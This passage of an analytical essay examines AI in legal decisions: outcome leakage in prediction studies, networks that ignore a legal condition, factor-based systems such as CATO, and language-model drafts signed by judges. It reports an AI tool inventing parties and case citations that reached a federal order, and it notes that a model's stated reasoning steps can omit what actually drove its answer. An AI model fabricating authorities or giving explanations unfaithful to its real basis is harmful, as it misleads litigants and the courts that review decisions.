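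Lawyers discouraged clients from suing long before they had software. Hildebrandt doesn't object to prediction as such, and McBride quotes her as writing that autonomy, accountability and justification "all depend on prediction", since nobody can answer for effects they could not have foreseen. Software makes the predictions more uniform. Ana could ask a second lawyer and get a different guess, but if both lawyers use the same program, both will tell her 20 per cent. Since few companies sell such predictions, this uniformity is still more of a danger than an observed effect.

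### Text that gives the answer away

Masha Medvedeva and co-authors found that many published "predictions" used text that already revealed the outcome, so some of the high accuracy figures come from a much easier task than prediction. McBride notes that systems usually score lower when tested with an appropriate set-up.

The problem arises when researchers train a system on published judgments and remove only the verdict. The court wrote the remaining text, including the statement of facts, usually after it knew the result. A judge who has decided for the bank may write that Ana failed to pay two bills, while one who has decided for Ana may write that she withheld two payments during a dispute. A program can learn to tell these descriptions apart without learning anything about contracts, and it would be useless to Ana before the trial, when no judge has described the facts yet.

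If a program can work out the verdict from judges' descriptions of the facts, those descriptions must lean towards the results. A judge may honestly record the facts that persuaded her and leave out the rest, without rationalising her decision. But a reader who wants to check her reasoning can't treat her statement of the facts as a neutral starting point.

### Right answers without the rule

Even a genuine prediction can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) generated artificial cases from known rules, so they knew what determined each outcome. They trained small neural networks on these cases and checked which rules the networks had learned.

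A 1993 experiment by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon used a set of rules for a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. Applicants must have reached pension age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid four of the last five contributions, be married to the patient, not be absent from the United Kingdom, and have no more than £3,000. The sixth condition is that they live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient. Each file also contained 52 irrelevant numbers.

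In the ordinary data, applicants who did not qualify failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network could reject nearly all of them without learning every condition. Bench-Capon had found that four conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of cases correctly. Steging and colleagues also tested the networks on harder cases, including two sets in which applicants met every condition except possibly the one being tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their simplest network.

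| Training cases | Ordinary cases | Applicants who fail at most one condition | Only age and sex matter | Only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 cases with near misses | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 cases with near misses | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the applicants in the distance test qualified, so a network would score 50 per cent by approving everyone. Training the networks on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little, while training them on rejected applicants who had failed exactly one condition helped far more.

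A list of influential features might not reveal such a fault. In the 1993 experiment, networks trained on near misses responded to age and sex, but they began approving women at 45 and men at 50. An explanation that named age and sex as important would have been correct, and it might have reassured an official.

Steging and colleagues also used real rules from the Dutch Civil Code on when a person must pay for damage. One requirement is imputability, which means that the wrongful act must be attributable to the person, for example because it was their fault. They reduced the rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to pay. Networks trained on about a third of the possible cases were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time on an ordinary test. When only imputability was missing, however, they mostly still found the person liable. Steging and colleagues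 put this error rate at 87.5 per cent for their largest network, but the networks' overall scores on the same test, 91 to 94 per cent, imply a rate between a half and three-quarters.

The networks could do this and remain accurate because only 16 of the 1,024 cases fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability completely would still get the other 1,008 right, or 98.4 per cent. But people seldom go to court over a claim that fails on four separate grounds, and the disputes that reach a judge often depend on a single contested point. Accuracy across all possible cases is therefore a poor guide to how a system would treat actual litigants.

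If a second program wrote up this network's outputs as judgments, it would cover imputability every time, because a competent Dutch judgment has to. A reader would find all the right norms in the text, even though the system had not reliably applied one of them.

Steging and colleagues tested their networks much as programmers test software, by checking one component at a time against a known answer. The method needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so the municipality that decides Parent A's claim could use it on a language model. Officials would write files that meet every condition for compensation except one. Unlike a planted hint, the missing condition should change the answer. The officials would first have to agree on the right answers, which is easy when a document is missing but hard when a condition depends on a word like "serious". The original experiments used small networks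 and artificial cases, so they don't show how often a modern language model fails to apply a condition.

### Building a decision from factors

Some older legal programs avoid this problem because they compute the legal argument itself. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, describes one called CATO, which deals with American trade secret disputes. It represents each case as a set of factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. Thirteen factors favour the owner of the information and thirteen favour the rival accused of taking it. Bench-Capon discusses an example with two decided cases and a new one.

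| Case | Factors for the owner | Factors for the rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The owner took security measures; the rival used deception | The owner had told outsiders; the information was available elsewhere | Owner |
| NoMeasures | The rival bribed an employee | The owner had told outsiders; the information was available elsewhere | Rival |
| Bribed (new) | The owner took security measures; the rival bribed an employee | The owner had told outsiders; others could work out the secret from the product | ? |

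CATO argues in three steps:

1. It cites the most similar case that the owner won. This is Deceived, where the owner had also taken security measures and told outsiders.
2. It looks for objections. Nobody used deception in the new case, others could work out the secret from the product, and the rival won NoMeasures, which is just as similar.
3. It answers them. Bribery can replace deception, since both are improper means, and the owner in NoMeasures had taken no security measures.

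The program can meet the remaining objection by citing Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court protected the recipe even though others could easily have copied it. Bench-Capon reads the decision as accepting that security measures alone can outweigh ease of copying, because the court did not mention the drink's uniqueness when it discussed this point. The decision could also be read more narrowly, as holding only that all the factors in Mason's favour, including uniqueness, together outweighed those in the distillery's favour.

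This reading relies on the reasons the court stated. The judges may have sympathised with Mason, as the American judges did with Horvat, but a later court has only their opinion to follow. In formal accounts based on CATO, a new decision is constrained if the opposite result would contradict the preferences shown in earlier decisions. A similar check would hold Ana's bank, when Clara applied, to the reason it had given Ana. Bench-Capon adds that real courts may not always respect the constraint.

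The explanation in such a system is faithful because the reader sees the argument that the program built. But the system requires a great deal of human work, because someone has to read every case and decide which of the 26 factors are present. Bench-Capon warns against relying on his own classifications in court. Another area of law would need a new list of factors, and new statutes or changing values can make an existing list obsolete. The arguments can also be hard to use. A version that does not group the factors by legal issue produces every possible rebuttal, sensible or not, and the reader has to work out which ones succeed.

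Researchers have therefore proposed combining factors with machine learning. In one design, a learned model reads the case and assigns the factors, and the system uses them to explain the outcome. The reader can follow the argument but can't see how the model decided, for example, that the owner had taken security measures. In another design, a separate factor-based system explains the learned model's output. It would cite real precedents and its argument might be sound, but it would be explaining a decision that the learned model had made.

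### Drafts that judges and officials sign

Language models can read a case file and draft a ruling without anyone assigning factors by hand. Nevada's unemployment benefits agency planned to use a Google service to draft appeal rulings, which would take five minutes each instead of three hours. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale explained on AUSPUBLAW in 2025 that the tool analyses the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommends a result. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees with it; otherwise, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

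An investigation follows only if the referee disagrees, so a busy referee has a reason to agree. Experts quoted in press reports warned that a decision signed carelessly could be hard to reverse, because a Nevada court reviewing the case cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

Judges have already issued orders containing a language model's mistakes. In July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In his order he named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an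 early draft, and that his chambers had filed the draft by mistake without the usual review. He has since introduced a new plan for handling draft opinions.

Even the corrected order cited a decision that does not exist, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanctions.

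According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeals judges asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Wingate might have had sound constitutional reasons for blocking the law before his clerk opened Perplexity, and the citations might only have been added to a decision he had already made. Or he might have believed them. Readers could not tell from the order which was true. Judge Jerry Smith evidently could not tell whose reasoning he was reviewing, since his opinion, quoted in Arrington's (2026) *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to suit a policy.

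Invented parties and cases are easy to catch because anyone can look them up. A ruling that cites only real cases but treats the one disputed condition too briefly would attract much less attention.

Officials face a different difficulty when a system gives no reasons. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the algorithm had flagged them, and more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI can make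 this harder.

A civil servant in that position could only look for grounds of her own. If she found and cited an unsigned form, her reason would have had nothing to do with why the authority had singled out the family. A language model could have made her work easier by supplying a reason with every flag, but, as the Center for Progressive Reform points out, nobody can guarantee that the stated reason is the actual basis for the model's output.

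The same question arises when agencies write general rules. The Trump administration has reportedly signalled that it plans to use AI in rulemaking, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026). American courts must set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and they look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* discusses prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step as a way to meet this standard. A court could read those steps, but planted-hint tests have shown that such steps can omit what changed the answer. The court might therefore find a rational connection in the text that played no part in the choice.

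### Whether the signature makes the reasons the judge's own

Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, but Pasquale rejects the analogy between a language model and a faster clerk. He argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has lived in, whereas a language model has no such experience and cannot appreciate what losing would mean to a claimant. McBride similarly writes that the way these systems produce text has nothing to do with legal reasoning.

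This has become hard to defend as a claim about what the systems can do, since GPT-5 chose the correct law far more reliably than federal judges in Posner and Saran's experiment. Pasquale's second argument doesn't depend on how well a model reasons, because some laws require a particular person to consider a case herself.

Pasquale's main example is Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case about a planned development on land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to "apply his own mind" to what the documents contained. Assistants could help him learn what was in them, but he could not simply accept their assessment of the arguments. Pasquale admits that this can't mean reading everything, since another minister faced more than 700 pages of submissions. He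 wants courts to revive such duties, and notes that American law puts more weight on the explanation than on whether anyone considered the case.

On this view, a referee who signs a Nevada draft unread has failed in her duty even if the draft is perfect. She has also rationalised the decision if the draft presents its reasons as her findings, because she made none. The ruling may still be legally justified, and another referee could defend it honestly. The case would be like that of the loan officer who finds Ana's defaults a week late, except that nobody at the agency has yet looked for the reasons that would justify the ruling.

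A referee who reads the file, tests the draft against it and would have refused to sign a bad one is in a different position. The model wrote the reasons first, but they persuaded her, as a lawyer's brief might. They are now her motivating reasons, and she gives them truthfully even if she knows nothing about how the model arrived at them. The test is whether a worse draft would have led her to a different decision.

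The order of work matters too. In the Shenzhen court that Liu and Li studied, the judge decides first and the model then drafts reasons for the result. If she tells the model why she decided, it does little more than write up her reasons. If she tells it only who should win, it has to generate reasons itself, and she rationalises her decision by signing them unless they happen to match her own. The risk is probably greatest when she is unsure. Judges also struggle to explain their decisions when they don't know what they ought to do, as Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* when arguing for a fairer comparison with machines. A judge who wavers between Ana and the bank might ask for a four-page draft in the bank's favour and be persuaded by its confident wording.

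### A record that could tell the difference

A signed ruling looks the same whether the judge considered the machine's draft or merely approved it. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* explains that in Canada, someone who claims that a tribunal improperly left its decision to a machine would need to show, among other things, how the tribunal used the machine. The losing party will rarely have this information, but a court or agency could keep it on file.

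| What the court keeps | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The judge's own dated note of her view and reasons, from before she saw a draft | Whether the signed reasons were already hers |
| Her instructions to the model and the documents she supplied | Whether she told it who should win, and whether it had the whole file |
| The first draft and every later version | What she corrected, and whether she changed anything that mattered |
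| A second draft from the same documents, arguing for the other side | Whether the model could defend either result equally well |

The first item would probably be the most valuable. Writing the note might also improve the decision, since Liu found that judges who wrote down their reasons before deciding were less biased. The last item would be a useful warning. If both drafts are equally convincing, the judge learns that the case is close and that the quality of the draft she prefers is no evidence that she is right.

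Courts would have to protect these files from their own staff. When Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors in Wingate's first order, his court replaced it on the docket with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one. The appeals judges could read the first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky". Judges would object that publishing their early thoughts would make them less frank. A court could address this by sealing the file and opening it only on strong evidence that nobody had really considered the case.

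Even a complete file may not show how carefully a judge considered a draft. She can write her note after only glancing at the draft, and she may leave it unchanged because she was careless or because it was good. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to find out whether officials rubber-stamp what others prepare, but he doubts that rubber-stamping is easy to define or verify, and notes that the audits would cost money.

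An agency could solve part of this problem by testing the referees as Steging and colleagues tested their networks. It would occasionally give a referee a draft that approves a claim although one legal condition is plainly missing, and stop the ruling before it reached anyone. A referee who signs several of these drafts is not checking that condition, even if her rulings state that it was met. The test would not reveal sympathies or dislikes that she has not noticed herself, but it would show whether the reasons she signs can still affect her decision.
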